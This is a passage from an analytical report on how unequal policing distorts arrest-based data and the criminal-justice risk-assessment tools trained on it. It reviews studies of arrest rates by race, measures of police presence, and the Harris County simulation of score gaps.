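A developer could partly correct for this by including the date of each arrest. If both people now face the same chance of arrest, the difference in past policing affects their records but not the outcome the model predicts. The model could therefore learn from rearrest data to give less weight to arrests from years of heavy enforcement. This correction fails for differences between neighbourhoods, because the heavier policing usually continues and affects the outcome as well. People also tend to offend less as they get older, which would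 affect the weight on an old arrest, so the developer could not read that weight as a measure of how policing had changed.

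## Measuring policing intensity and the chance of arrest

Police record arrests, but measuring the chance of arrest also requires a count of offences, which is harder to get because it must include those police never heard about. Researchers have estimated offences from incident reports, surveys of victims and offenders, and direct observation. Others have instead measured policing intensity by tracking where officers spend their time.

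### Incident reports with a described offender

When someone reports an assault, the officer usually writes down the victim's description of the attacker, including race, even if police never find the attacker. Many American departments send these reports to the FBI through the National Incident-Based Reporting System. A researcher can then calculate, for each racial group, the share of incidents that led to an arrest.

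*On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense* measured how often police made an arrest in about 3.5 million violent incidents in 16 states between 2007 and 2016. Each incident had one victim and one offender, both recorded as black or white. Police made an arrest in 56% of the incidents with a white offender and 42% of those with a black offender.

| Offence | Arrest rate, white offenders | Arrest rate, black offenders |
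|---|---|---|
| Murder | 73% | 67% |
| Rape | 27% | 25% |
| Robbery | 36% | 19% |
| Aggravated assault | 62% | 44% |
| Simple assault | 57% | 43% |

Tennessee's statewide arrest rate was lower for black offenders than for white offenders, although heavier policing of black people might be expected to produce more arrests per offence. Much of the gap comes from where the incidents happened. In Memphis, 26% of simple assaults led to an arrest and 89% of the offenders were black. In and around Nashville, the arrest rate was 54% and 57% of the offenders were black. Within each area, police arrested black and white offenders at similar rates. But Memphis accounted for 51% of Tennessee's incidents with a black offender and only 5% of those with a white offender, so its low arrest rate pulled down the statewide figure for black offenders.

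Suppose the two cities had the same number of assaults, and police in each arrested black and white offenders at the same rate. Across both cities, the arrest rate would still be 48% for white offenders and 37% for black offenders. Michigan has the same pattern. Detroit police made an arrest in 20% of simple assaults, compared with 43% in the rest of the state. Detroit had 36% of the state's incidents with a black offender but 2% of those with a white offender.

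Place explains only part of the gap, since a smaller gap remains within many individual police agencies. The paper suggests two reasons why arrest rates are lower where more offenders are black. Police may put less effort into solving less serious violent crimes when the victims are black. Or residents who distrust the police, perhaps after years of street stops, may be less willing to help them. Most of the violence was between people of the same race, so either reason would mainly protect black offenders from arrest. The records contain too little about investigations and witnesses to tell which matters more.

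Differences in record-keeping could also produce part of the pattern. An agency that never submitted its unsolved cases would appear to make an arrest in almost every case. The arrest rate for simple assault ranged from under 35% in Arkansas to 82% in Vermont, and differences in policing alone are unlikely to explain so wide a range.

The difference between cities affects a risk-assessment tool even if no officer treats black and white suspects differently. A tool trained on rearrests from across Tennessee would tend to underestimate reoffending in Memphis, where most offenders are black.

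The method has other weaknesses. It counts a wrongful arrest as a solved case, and it classes most Hispanic people as white. The records do not identify offenders, so nobody can tell whether ten incidents involved ten people or one. They give the chance of arrest per incident, whereas a risk assessment tool predicts whether a person will be arrested at least once over a year or two. The records also cover only crimes that police know about, and in 2019 police learned of only about two in five violent victimisations.

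### Adding the crimes that victims did not report

Several of the same researchers later tried to account for crimes missing from police records. In *Estimating the Likelihood of Arrest from Police Records*, Fogliato, Kuchibhotla and colleagues (2023) combined incident reports from the same 16 states with the National Crime Victimization Survey, which asks a sample of American households about crimes they have experienced and whether the police found out about them.

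They worked in two steps. From 11,145 incidents in the survey, they estimated π, the probability that police learn of a crime, based on details such as the type of offence, any injury or weapon, and whether the victim knew the offender. They then calculated π for each of about 3.3 million incidents in police records. If crimes of a certain kind have a π of 0.25, each one in the records stands for four that took place. The estimated chance of arrest is therefore

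arrests / sum of (1/π) over all recorded incidents

Suppose police record three assaults, whose probabilities of being recorded (π) were 0.8, 0.5 and 0.25, and make one arrest. Weighting each record by 1/π gives an estimated 1.25 + 2 + 4 = 7.25 assaults. The estimated chance of arrest is therefore about 14% per assault, compared with 33% per recorded assault.

A method from 1979 used a single reporting rate for each type of crime and racial group. That would be inaccurate here because the two datasets contain different mixes of crimes. For example, the victim knew the offender in about 60% of the aggravated assaults in the survey and 85% of those in the police data.

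In this table, the first figure in each pair is for black offenders and the second for white offenders.

| Offence | Police learn of it | Arrest rate, recorded offences | Arrest rate, all offences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sex offence | 21%, 19% | 22%, 24% | 5%, 5% |
| Robbery | 55%, 51% | 17%, 33% | 9%, 17% |
| Aggravated assault | 63%, 60% | 40%, 56% | 25%, 34% |
| Simple assault | 47%, 45% | 38%, 50% | 18%, 22% |

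Overall, the estimated chance of arrest for a violent offence was 17% for black offenders and 21% for white offenders. Police learned of a slightly larger share of the crimes with black offenders, which narrowed the gap a little.

Fogliato and colleagues then compared offences with similar characteristics and took into account the state, the size of the population served and the number of officers. The racial difference almost disappeared for sex offences and both kinds of assault. For robbery, the odds of arrest were still 1.23 times as high for white offenders as for black offenders. If a black offender had a 9% chance of arrest, a white offender in the same circumstances would have a chance of about 11%, a much smaller gap than the one between 9% and 17% in the table.

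The adjusted figures better show whether police treat similar offences alike, but the unadjusted gap matters more for a risk-assessment tool. If robbers in big cities are less likely to be caught, for whatever reason, fewer of them will have a rearrest in the training data.

Even the small adjusted gaps are averages across different situations. In assaults on white victims, the offender's race made almost no difference to the estimated chance of arrest, but in assaults on black victims, white offenders were more likely than black offenders to be arrested.

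The most questionable assumption is that crimes with the same recorded details are equally likely to reach the police everywhere. The public version of the survey gives the broad region and whether the crime happened in a metropolitan area, but not the city. If people in Memphis report a smaller share of otherwise similar assaults than people in Nashville, the estimate won't reflect this, even though differences between cities account for much of the racial gap. The method also assumes that police record every crime they hear about. If they don't, the true chances of arrest are lower than those in the table. The figures for sex offences are especially uncertain because so few victims go to the police, and a more flexible statistical model gave noticeably higher reporting rates for these offences.

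### What people say about their own offending

Drug possession and drink-driving usually have no victim to interview, so researchers ask people about their own offending. *Racial Disparities in the Enforcement of Marijuana Violations in the US* (2022) estimates the rate of marijuana offences from the national drug survey and compares it with arrests. One version of the estimate counts the days on which people say they used the drug. This is better than counting users, because a daily user gives police many more opportunities to make an arrest than someone who smokes twice a year. But it still assumes that every day of use carries the same risk of arrest, which Burns and colleagues' evidence on purchases gives reason to doubt.

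In a dissertation on St. Louis, Gaston notes that black Americans are arrested for drug offences at nearly five times the rate of white Americans, although most data on offending show they are no more likely to use or sell drugs. Gaston also found that differences in drug involvement did not explain the racial gap in arrests across the city's neighbourhoods between 2009 and 2013.

Estimates from self-reported offending depend on people telling the truth. If everyone hides the same share of their offences, the estimated chance of arrest is too high, but comparisons between groups remain correct. If one group hides a larger share, the comparisons are wrong too. Suppose two groups each commit 1,000 offences and police make 20 arrests in each, so the chance of arrest is 2% for both. If the first group admits to 800 offences and the second to 500, the estimates are 2.5% and 4%. The second group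 seems to face much heavier policing only because it admits to fewer offences. Such a difference is plausible because people who have had more trouble with the police may be less candid with an interviewer.

Grunwald's check for this problem in the Pathways to Desistance study was mostly reassuring, but the participants came only from Philadelphia and Maricopa County, Arizona. Memory is another source of error, particularly for frequent offences. Someone who has driven drunk dozens of times is unlikely to know the exact number. Household surveys also leave out people in jail, who may include some of the most frequent offenders.

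Researchers can also reach different conclusions from the same answers. Fogliato and colleagues cite two earlier analyses of the Pathways data that, unlike Grunwald's, found no racial disparity in arrests. The estimates for violence are more consistent. A survey of American inmates in the 1970s produced arrest rates close to those from the two-step method and also showed no evidence of a racial disparity.

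### Counting offences without the police

A few studies have observed offences directly. In *Race and Drug Law Enforcement in Seattle*, Beckett (2008) compared people who sold drugs with people police arrested for selling them. Observers watched two outdoor drug markets in 2007, and clients of the city's needle exchanges answered questions about who had supplied their drugs. Beckett also used school surveys, treatment admissions and drug-related deaths to find out who used which drugs.

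These sources indicated that most people selling serious drugs in Seattle were white, with the possible exception of crack cocaine sellers. Yet black people, who made up 8% of the city's population, accounted for 67% of arrests for selling serious drugs in a four-month sample from 2005 and 2006. Beckett estimated that a black seller downtown was 13.6 times as likely to be arrested as a white seller.

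A ratio of this kind doesn't require a count of every drug sale. Suppose that one group makes up 20% of sellers and 60% of those arrested, while everyone else makes up 80% of sellers and 40% of those arrested. The ratio of their chances of arrest is

(60/20) / (40/80) = 6

However, this gives only a relative chance. The result would be 6 whether police arrested 1% of sellers or half of them.

Beckett attributes the disparity mainly to a focus on crack. About 73% of the arrests for selling serious drugs involved crack, and 73% of the people arrested for selling crack were black. Fewer than 20% of those arrested for selling other serious drugs were black. Residents' complaints did not explain the focus on crack, because most did not name a drug and their locations bore little relation to where the arrests took place. The risk of violence did not explain it either, since people arrested for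 crack were the least likely to have a dangerous weapon.

The American Civil Liberties Union and a public defender organisation commissioned the report for a lawsuit over selective enforcement in Seattle, which is a reason for some caution, though the police department supplied the arrest data. Coverage is a more important problem, because observers could see only outdoor sales, and people who use needle exchanges probably know more about the heroin trade than about crack. If these sources missed many black crack sellers, the 13.6 figure is too high, but only a very large error would remove a gap of that size.

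Speeding is easier to measure because phones record it automatically. In *Measuring racial and ethnic disparities in traffic enforcement with large-scale telematics data*, Cai, Gaebler and colleagues (2022) used data from about 25 million trips by 270,000 drivers in ten American cities. For each police beat (the area a patrol covers), they calculated the share of driving time spent at least 15 km/h (about 9 mph) above the limit. They compared this with nearly 800,000 police stops for speeding.

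People sped about equally often in white and non-white neighbourhoods, with a correlation of 0.04 between speeding and the share of non-white residents. But after adjusting for speeding and total driving time, the model estimated that a beat with 75% non-white residents had about 20% more stops than one with 75% white residents. The estimates varied widely between cities. In Mesa, Arizona, the non-white beat had nearly three times as many stops, while in Houston it had about 45% fewer. The Houston result disappeared under another standard statistical model, so the evidence for it is weaker.

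Cai and colleagues trace these differences partly to how tightly police concentrate their work. In every city, areas containing 10% of the population had 56% to 76% of the speeding stops. If police pick a few roads for enforcement, the racial makeup of the surrounding neighbourhoods can raise or lower the average.

The phone data did not include drivers' race, so this study could compare neighbourhoods but not individuals. *High-frequency location data show that race affects citations and fines for speeding* (2025) compares individuals, using data on 222,838 drivers for the ride-hailing company Lyft in Florida. The researchers matched each driver's recorded speed to citations, and estimated race from photographs, names and addresses. At the same speed, drivers from racial and ethnic minorities were 24% to 33% more likely to be cited than white drivers. According to the Ford School of Public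 Policy's *Drivers of color more likely to be ticketed than white counterparts* (2025), the study found no discernible racial difference in speeding.

The researchers infer animus against minorities, since accidents and repeat offences did not explain the gap. That inference is less certain than the measured gap, because other differences between encounters could have influenced the officers. The Becker Friedman Institute, a research centre at the University of Chicago, also cautions that the results may not apply outside Florida or to drivers who don't work for Lyft. The results also concern speeding tickets rather than arrests. These studies show that police can enforce the same conduct unequally, but they do not provide a chance of arrest for use in a risk-assessment tool.

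### Why the direction depends on the offence

In these studies, black people faced a higher chance of enforcement for drug dealing and, in Florida, speeding, but often a lower chance for robbery and assault. This is probably because the cases begin differently. An arrest for a reported robbery depends on whether detectives can identify the robber and witnesses will help. An arrest for drug dealing depends more on how many officers are nearby and what they are looking for.

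A neighbourhood can have too little detective work and too much street enforcement at the same time. If frequent street searches make residents less willing to talk to detectives, heavy drug enforcement could lower the arrest rate for robbery. *On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense* mentions over-policing as one thing that can damage trust in this way.

Suppose the chance of arrest for each robbery is 15% in one district and 25% in another, while the chance for each drug sale is 4% in the first and 2% in the second. Someone who commits two robberies has a 28% probability of at least one arrest in the first district and 44% in the second. For someone who commits one robbery and makes ten drug sales, the figures are 43% and 39%. Arrest records would make the first district's residents look less dangerous than they are if they mostly committed robberies and more dangerous if they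 also sold drugs, so no single adjustment for policing could correct both errors.

In practice, the two kinds of offence are hard to separate. *Heterogeneous causal effects of neighborhood policing in New York City* (2020) uses a list of 55 minor offences that police in New York usually discover themselves, and calls arrests for them "proactive". A high number of these arrests suggests active policing, but it could also mean that more people are committing those offences. Calls from the public also prompt many street stops. *A Causal Framework to Evaluate Racial Bias in Law Enforcement Systems* (2024) linked 34,009 pedestrian stops in New York between 2018 and 2020 to emergency calls, and found that 62% of the stops had begun with a call. Callers therefore influence whom police stop, and they may have biases of their own.

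### Where officers spend their time

The number of officers in a city is easy to find but is a weak indicator of the chance of arrest. In the 16-state data, police agencies where a larger share of offenders were black had slightly more officers per resident. But they also had more crime, and the number of officers per violent incident was unrelated to the share of black offenders. In the regressions by Fogliato and colleagues, an extra officer per 1,000 residents was associated with almost no change in the odds of arrest for a violent offence. A headcount combines detectives, patrol officers and people at desks. It also covers a whole city, so it can't be used to compare policing between streets.

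Chen, Christensen and colleagues (2025), in *Smartphone Data Reveal Neighborhood-Level Racial Disparities in Police Presence*, measured police presence using anonymous location data from more than 50 million phones in 2017. If a phone appeared in a police station on at least five days in a month, they assumed that it belonged to a police employee. They then looked for a shift pattern in which the phone went from home to the station, moved around the city, and returned to the station and then home. This gave them 9,833 likely patrol officers in 21 large American cities. They added up the hours these officers spent in each census block group, an area with roughly 1,000 residents, excluding travel above 50 mph.

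Within a city, officers spent about 5% more time in a neighbourhood for each additional 10 percentage points in its share of black residents. Some of this difference could reflect a greater need for police. It fell to about 3% when the researchers controlled for population, income, education, nearby homicides and the share of residents who returned their census forms, a sign of community engagement. They chose homicides because police are unlikely to miss them, whereas counts of most other crimes depend partly on how many officers are around. But homicides are rare, and may be a poor guide to the demand for police in many places.

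Six of the cities also published the locations of arrests. In these cities, after the same adjustments, neighbourhoods where the black share of residents was 10 percentage points higher had about 15% more arrests, 7% more police hours and 6% more arrests per hour. Chen and colleagues conclude that police presence accounts for 57% of the difference in arrests between neighbourhoods, and arrests per hour for the rest. Without the adjustments, police presence accounts for only 38%, so this estimate is not very robust. Nor does it explain why officers made more arrests per hour in neighbourhoods with more black residents. They may have been stricter, or come across more offences.

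In New York, Franchi, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting disparities in police deployments using dashcam data*, looked for police cars in 24.8 million images from cameras in ride-hailing vehicles and taxis. They trained an image-recognition model to find the cars, then used a hand-checked sample to correct for its mistakes. If p is the share of images in which the model finds a police car, the corrected share is

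p × (share of these images that really show one) + (1 − p) × (share of the other images that really show one)

In residential areas, black and Hispanic New Yorkers lived where police cars were 1.08 times as common as the city average. The figure was 0.95 for white residents and 0.81 for Asian residents. Poorer residential areas also had more police cars than richer ones. The main analysis covered only a few weeks in late 2020, during the pandemic, and the model could not detect unmarked cars or officers on foot.

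Police presence can be a poor measure of policing intensity. Gramercy had the most police cars of any neighbourhood, at 4.28 times the city average, probably because a police training centre is there. Wealthy commercial districts such as Hudson Yards also had many. An officer guarding an office tower adds to police presence but may never search anyone who works inside. Visible police can also deter crime, in which case extra patrols would raise the chance of arrest for each offence while reducing the number of offences.

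Other sources could reveal more about what officers do. *Police Behavior Patterns Through Radio Analysis* (2026), for instance, studies police activity through radio traffic.

### People whom police saw but did not stop

Stop records are an incomplete measure of policing intensity because they leave out everyone whom an officer noticed but did not stop. Knox, Lowe and Mummolo (2020) explain in *Administrative Records Mask Racially Biased Policing* why this omission can hide bias.

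Suppose officers see 1,000 people from each of two groups. They stop 50 people from group A and arrest 10 of them. In group B they stop people on weaker grounds, so they stop 200 and arrest 20.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People seen | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| People stopped | 50 | 200 |
| People arrested | 10 | 20 |
| Arrests per stop | 20% | 10% |
| Arrests per person seen | 1% | 2% |

The stop records contain only the second and third rows. An analyst who used them would find that police were half as likely to arrest someone from group B after a stop, but would miss that people in group B were twice as likely to be arrested after an officer saw them.

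New York's stop-and-frisk database has more than 5 million entries from 2003 to 2013, but it includes only people who were stopped. *Causal inference and racial bias in policing* (2024) adds anonymous data on phone movements to estimate who was in each part of the city and could have met the police there. This is better than assuming that everyone stays in their home neighbourhood, but officers may not see everyone in the same area. The Lyft data go further by including drivers who did not get a ticket. In a commentary in *Science*, *New data fill long-standing gaps in the study of policing* (2025), Knox and a co-author argue that such data could help solve this kind of problem.

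### From an area to a person

Even a perfect map of police activity would not give an individual's chance of arrest. Suppose police carry out 500 searches a year in a neighbourhood of 1,000 people, an average of 0.5 per resident. If 50 young men account for 400 of the searches, they average eight each, while everyone else averages about 0.1. A tool that assigned 0.5 to every resident would greatly underestimate how often the young men are searched and overestimate the rate for everyone else almost fivefold.

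Franchi and colleagues have to assume that everyone in a block group is equally likely to see a police car. They use small areas to make this more plausible, but two neighbours may still spend their evenings in different places, and an officer who sees both may stop only one. The Florida results are direct evidence that people who behave the same way can have different chances of enforcement.

People also travel, so someone who lives on a quiet street may work in a heavily patrolled shopping district. An address in court records would show only the street. Cai and colleagues found a strong correlation (0.83) between the share of non-white residents in a police beat and the share of non-white drivers among those stopped for speeding there. Home neighbourhood is therefore a reasonable guide to the racial makeup of the people police stop in an area, but not to how often police stop any one person.

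To calculate a person's chance of arrest, a researcher would need data on that person's offences, encounters with police and arrests over the same period. Self-report studies come closest because they can link a participant's offences to their arrests, but they rarely measure that person's exposure to policing. The phone and dashcam studies measure exposure by place and cannot link it to the later records of individual residents.

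## How far unequal policing shifts the scores of real tools

To measure how much unequal policing changes a risk score, researchers have to link chances of arrest to real people's records. *The Progression of Disparities within the Criminal Justice System* (2023), by Miri Zilka and colleagues, describes what they believe is the first attempt. They wanted to measure how much higher published tools score black people than white people who have committed similar offences. No dataset lists the offences that police missed, so they took real arrest records and simulated the rest.

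### Comparing people with the same arrests

The records came from Harris County, Texas, which includes Houston, and covered 1992 to 2012. They identify each person across cases, so the researchers could reconstruct individual criminal records. For a random sample of 10,000 people, they calculated four scores:

- the Public Safety Assessment's score for a new criminal arrest
- its score for a new violent criminal arrest
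- the Virginia Pretrial Risk Assessment Instrument (VPRAI), a points score for defendants awaiting trial
- OGRS3, the third version of the Offender Group Reconviction Scale used in England and Wales

None of these uses race as an input. COMPAS is missing because its formula is secret.

Some of the scores are approximations. The records had no information on three of the Virginia tool's nine items (outstanding warrants, length of residence and employment). For OGRS3, arrests that did not lead to a conviction replaced British cautions. Harris County later adopted the PSA, according to Arnold Ventures' *Data-Driven Tool Gives Harris County Judges New Way*.

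The researchers then matched people of the same sex and age band (18–29, or 30 and over) who had similar numbers of arrests for each type of offence. For example, they would match a white man of 25 who had one arrest for aggravated assault to black men under 30 who also had one. On average, black people scored higher than their white matches by 0.5% to 2.8% of a tool's range.

Even this small gap could have causes other than policing. Defendants in the same age band can score differently, because the PSA adds 2 points for a defendant aged 22 or younger and none for one aged 25. The tools also use convictions, pending charges or prison sentences, which can differ between people with the same arrests.

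### Adding the offences that police missed

The second comparison needed an estimate of undetected offences. Zilka and colleagues took arrest rates by age, sex and race from the national surveys of drug use and crime victims. For each type of offence they then calculated

offences = arrests / arrest rate

Suppose there are two groups of 100 men, and every man has one drug arrest. If 10% of drug offences lead to arrest in the first group and 4% in the second, the first group has committed 1,000 offences and the second 2,500, an average of 10 and 25 per man. The first group's arrest rate is 2.5 times the second's, which is a realistic ratio for some groups. In *Differential Enforcement and the Progression of Disparities within the Criminal Justice System*, an earlier version of the work, Zilka, Ashurst and colleagues (2022) estimated that police arrested black men over 30 about 2.5 times as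 often as white men over 30 for drug offences and driving under the influence.

People with no arrest record commit some of these offences, so the researchers included a parameter, λ, for the share that belongs to people in the records:

undetected offences = λ × offences − arrests

In the main run, λ was 1, which assigns every offence to someone with a record. If λ were 0.5, the two groups of men would have 400 and 1,150 undetected offences.

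The next step was to decide who had committed them. A computer handed out the undetected offences at random within each group, but favoured people with more arrests for the same type of offence. A person's chance of receiving each one was proportional to

average undetected offences per person in the group + ω × the person's own arrests

The parameter ω sets how closely undetected offending follows arrests. If the group average is 9 and ω is 1, someone with three arrests has a weight of 12 and someone with one arrest has a weight of 10, so the first is only 20% more likely to be assigned each offence. If ω is 10, the weights are 39 and 19, so the first is about twice as likely. The main run used an ω of 1 and processed the records in ten-year windows, so that an arrest at 18 would not add offences at 40.

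Finally, the researchers matched people again by sex, age band and number of offences, this time counting the simulated ones. This changed only whom each person was compared with, since everyone's risk score stayed the same.

| Score | Black–white gap, matched on arrests (% of range) | Black–white gap, matched on estimated offences (% of range) | Second gap in the tool's own units |
|---|---|---|---|
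| PSA, new criminal arrest | 1.1 | 7.1 | 0.36 of a level |
| PSA, new violent criminal arrest | 0.9 | 4.7 | 0.23 of a level |
| OGRS3 | 0.5 | 4.5 | 4.3 percentage points |
| VPRAI | 2.8 | 10.7 | 0.54 of a point |

The gap grew for every tool. Zilka and colleagues suggest that the PSA's general score has a larger gap than its violence score because it is more sensitive to arrests for drugs and driving under the influence. The increase was larger for men than for women. On the PSA's general score, the gap grew by 8.3 points for men under 30 and 1.7 points for women under 30, although the figure for women varied so much between runs that it could be zero.

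For Hispanic people the second comparison changed little. Compared with white people who were not Hispanic, their gap went from 0.8 to 0.9 points on the PSA's general score and stayed at 0.3 on its violence score. It fell from 1.2 to 0.9 on OGRS3 and from 0.6 to 0.2 on VPRAI. (The published table appears to swap the headings for the last two tools, since the differences it lists fit only this order.)

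These results are weak evidence about policing. The victim survey had too few Hispanic offenders to produce reliable arrest rates, so the researchers used white people's rates for every crime except drug crimes and driving under the influence. Hispanic ethnicity in the Harris County database is also a guess based on surnames. When the researchers changed λ and ω, the Hispanic results changed much more than the black–white ones, and the value of λ they happened to use in the main run gave the smallest gap.

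### What a few points mean for a defendant

PSA scores are whole numbers from 1 to 6, so an average gap of 0.36 levels could mean that 36 out of 100 black people score one level higher than their white matches and the other 64 score the same.

Validation studies give a rough idea of how much risk each level represents. *Scaling Pretrial Risk Assessment* (Severson, Ferguson and Goldberg, 2025) studied felony defendants in two judicial districts of New Mexico. The share with no new criminal activity before trial fell from 92% at the lowest level to about 60% at the highest. That is a drop of about 32 percentage points over five steps, or 6.4 per step if the steps are equal. A2J Lab's *Validation of the PSA in McLean County IL* (2025) found some evidence that the steps are roughly equal. On these figures, 0.36 of a level corresponds to about 2.3 percentage points in the predicted probability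 of new criminal activity.

Even a one-level shift can matter because courts often act on cut-offs. Suppose a court holds a detention hearing for anyone at level 5 or above. Among 1,000 black defendants, 150 would be at level 4 and 100 at level 5 or 6 if there were no gap. If 36% of the defendants at each level move up by one, 54 people move from level 4 to level 5, and the number of hearings rises from 100 to 154. Defendants who move from level 2 to level 3 still don't get a hearing.

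However, the shift may not be the same at every score. The 2022 version compared the estimated offending of black and white people with the same PSA score. At low scores, the estimates were lower for black people on average. At high scores, the results were mixed and depended heavily on ω. The evidence is therefore weakest for the defendants closest to a detention threshold, and the estimate of 54 extra hearings could be far too high.

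### Assumptions that no data can settle

Zilka and colleagues repeated the analysis with λ between 0.3 and 1, ω between 1 and 10, and windows of 5 to 20 years. They also changed the bands for counting offences and the method of smoothing the arrest rates. The black–white gap persisted throughout, and its size depended more on the tool than on λ or ω. The true values could still lie outside these ranges or differ between groups. The researchers kept ω the same for every group and type of offence, although they acknowledge that it probably varies.

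They also tried estimating λ from data, which made the black–white gap slightly smaller. For drugs and driving under the influence, they took people in the national survey who had ever been arrested and calculated the share who admitted the offence in the past year. For driving under the influence, that share among men over 34 was 51% for black men and 38% for white men. But the formula requires a different number, the share of all such offences committed by people with a record. If 40 of 100 people with a record drive drunk, and so do 160 of 900 people without one, the first share is 40%. The second is 20% if all 200 drunk drivers do so equally often.

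The arrest rates have a similar problem. For drugs and driving under the influence, the rates are based on people who admitted the offence in the past year rather than on separate acts, so dividing arrests by such a rate gives a figure closer to the number of active offenders than to the number of offences.

The rates are also national averages, and Harris County may have policed drugs more or less equally than the country as a whole. To test this, the researchers multiplied all the arrest rates for black people by two, three and five:

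| Score | Original rates | Doubled | Tripled | Multiplied by five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PSA, new criminal arrest | 7.1 | 8.5 | 11.1 | 14.2 |
| PSA, new violent criminal arrest | 4.7 | 6.1 | 7.7 | 9.7 |
| OGRS3 | 4.5 | 5.0 | 6.6 | 8.6 |
| VPRAI | 10.7 | 11.3 | 14.3 | 18.2 |

Multiplying the rates by five roughly doubled most of the gaps. The researchers did not try smaller differences in arrest rates, because they wanted to illustrate how much harm was possible.

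### Would the gap disappear under equal policing?

Doubling the arrest rates for black people had surprisingly little effect. On VPRAI the gap rose by only about half a point, close to the variation between runs. Zilka and colleagues suggest that fewer people can be matched when the groups' estimated offending differs more. Another possible explanation is that part of the gap comes from the matching procedure and would remain if police treated everyone alike.

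Suppose police make an arrest for 10% of offences in each of two groups. In the first group, a quarter of people have one arrest and the rest have three. In the second, three-quarters have one arrest and the rest have three. With ω at 1, the procedure gives people with one arrest an average total of 22 offences in the first group and 14 in the second, even though they have the same record and the same chance of arrest. The totals differ because the procedure assigns most undetected offences according to the group's average.

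Matching people on these totals no longer ensures that they have similar arrest records. Among people with 10 to 19 offences, the first group would average about 1.9 arrests and the second about 1.4. A tool would score the first group higher, and the difference would look like an effect of unequal arrest rates, even though the rates in this example are equal.

The Harris County records have the feature that causes this problem. For every type of violent, sexual and property offence, and in both age bands, a larger share of black men than white men had at least two arrests. The problem should shrink as ω rises, because undetected offences then follow individual records more closely. With ω at 10, the totals of 22 and 14 would become 16 and 12. The procedure probably does not account for all of the increase, since the measured gaps were fairly stable as ω changed. A run with equal arrest rates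 would show how much it accounts for, and would be simple to add to the study.

Violent offences raise a further doubt, because the incident records in *On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense* show lower arrest rates for black offenders than for white offenders. For robbery, the rates are 19% for black offenders and 36% for white offenders, so 100 arrests in each group correspond to about 526 and 278 robberies. Adding the undetected robberies would then tend to narrow the black–white gap in scores, or even reverse it. But in Harris County the gap on the PSA's violence score grew from 0.9 to 4.7 points.

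Both findings could be right, because drug enforcement can raise the violence score, which also counts pending charges and earlier convictions of any kind. Even so, the increase in the violence score is less convincing than the increase in the general score. The direction of the arrest-rate gap is better established for drugs, where the main uncertainty is how many points the gap adds.

The researchers argue that their estimates could be too low because national averages hide places with much larger disparities, and because the county's files cover only court cases and so omit arrests that prosecutors dropped. Both reasons are plausible, but neither offsets the matching problem by a known amount. The increase to between 4.5 and 11 points is best read as a sign of what an evaluation based on arrests could miss, and a court could not subtract it from a defendant's score as a correction.

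### Later evidence, including from Britain

Nobody appears to have repeated the 2023 study in another county or with other tools. In their 2024 review, Neil and Zanger-Tishler set out a research agenda for measuring this kind of bias. Two years later, Jorgensen and colleagues, including Zilka, still cited the 2023 study as the demonstration of this bias in reoffending tools and offered no new estimate. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai estimate a gap of 12% to 19% in recorded recidivism, not in scores, between otherwise similar black and white people in the COMPAS data.

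Most new evidence on deployed tools comes from validation studies, which compare scores with arrests or convictions. Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research reports that researchers in Fulton County, Georgia, found no evidence that the PSA scored people of colour above their actual outcome rates. Calibration tests against rearrest, including this one, cannot detect unequal chances of arrest. Severson and colleagues could not compare racial groups because 65% of their New Mexico sample had no data on race or ethnicity.

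The 4.5-point gap for OGRS3 comes from applying a British formula to Texan records and American arrest rates, so it is not an estimate for Britain. In the Ministry of Justice's own check, Craik and colleagues followed people who started community sentences in England and Wales in the second half of 2018. OGRS3 predicted that 51.8% of black people and 52.8% of white people would have a proven reoffence within two years. The actual figures were 49.0% and 48.9%. The tool therefore overpredicted reoffending for both groups, slightly more for white people.

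For serious nonsexual violence, the version of the predictor that uses only fixed factors, such as age and criminal history, instead underestimated black people's rate of proven offending. It predicted 1.7%, but the actual rate was 2.7%. For white people, it predicted 1.7% and the actual rate was 1.6%. Recalibrating this version separately by ethnicity would raise black people's scores. Whether the higher scores would be closer to actual rates of violence depends on how often such offences by each group lead to a conviction, which the revalidation did not measure. Repeating the Harris County exercise for England and Wales would require arrest and conviction rates by ethnicity that take into account offences the police never learned of.

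## Changing the features or the outcome

A developer who has no measure of policing can still change a tool's features or the outcome it predicts. The simplest change is to drop a feature that probably carries information about policing, such as postcode.

### Postcodes in Durham

Durham Constabulary, a police force in the north-east of England, did this with HART. *Algorithmic risk assessment policing models* (Oswald, Grace and colleagues, 2018) describes the first version, which used 34 predictors and records of about 104,000 custody events between 2008 and 2012. HART sorted people under arrest into low, moderate and high risk. Those at moderate risk could join Checkpoint, a programme that deals with causes of offending such as addiction and lets people who complete it avoid a conviction.

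Two of the predictors were postcodes. WIRED UK reported in *UK police are using AI to inform custodial decisions* that the force was removing the one covering the first four characters, amid concern that the tool could discriminate against people from poorer areas. Andrew Wooff, a criminologist, warned that police could amplify existing patterns of offending if they responded to forecasts of high-risk postcodes.

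The change removed only some of policing's influence on the predictions, because the plan kept the second postcode predictor and most of the others described the person's offending history, which also depends on past policing. Dropping a postcode predictor can also make predictions of offending less accurate if it carries enough information about conduct. Oswald and colleagues report that HART's forecasts were right for 62.8% of custody events in 2013, but that test came before the change and so doesn't show how the change affected accuracy.

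Checkpoint took only people rated moderate risk, so a heavily policed postcode could make a suspect eligible by raising their rating from low to moderate, or exclude them by raising it from moderate to high. The campaign group Fair Trials reports in *FOI reveals over 12,000 people profiled by flawed Durham police predictive AI* that Durham police assessed more than 12,000 people with HART between 2016 and 2021.

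### Arrests and county in Pennsylvania

A 2010 state law required the Pennsylvania Commission on Sentencing to adopt a risk assessment tool for judges, and the commission spent almost ten years on it. The commission's *Proposed 7th Edition Sentencing Guidelines, Amendment 4; Proposed Sentence Risk Assessment Instrument* (2017) used arrests for its risk scales and recidivism rates, though staff were already removing arrests that a lower court had dismissed. Its *Proposed Sentence Risk Assessment Instrument* (2018) listed seven factors: age, gender, number of prior convictions, types of prior conviction, type of current conviction, multiple current convictions, and juvenile record. The list did not include prior arrests or county. In 2015, the commission had studied the effect of removing county, according to the research list on its *Risk Assessment* page.

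The commission approved a later version by 7 votes to 2 in September 2019, and it took effect in July 2020. Justia's *Pennsylvania Code* lists the same factors for the final rule, along with a requirement to publish information on racial impact after the first year. Critics still objected that criminal history is itself discriminatory data, according to WITF's *New risk analysis approved for use by Pennsylvania judges* (2019).

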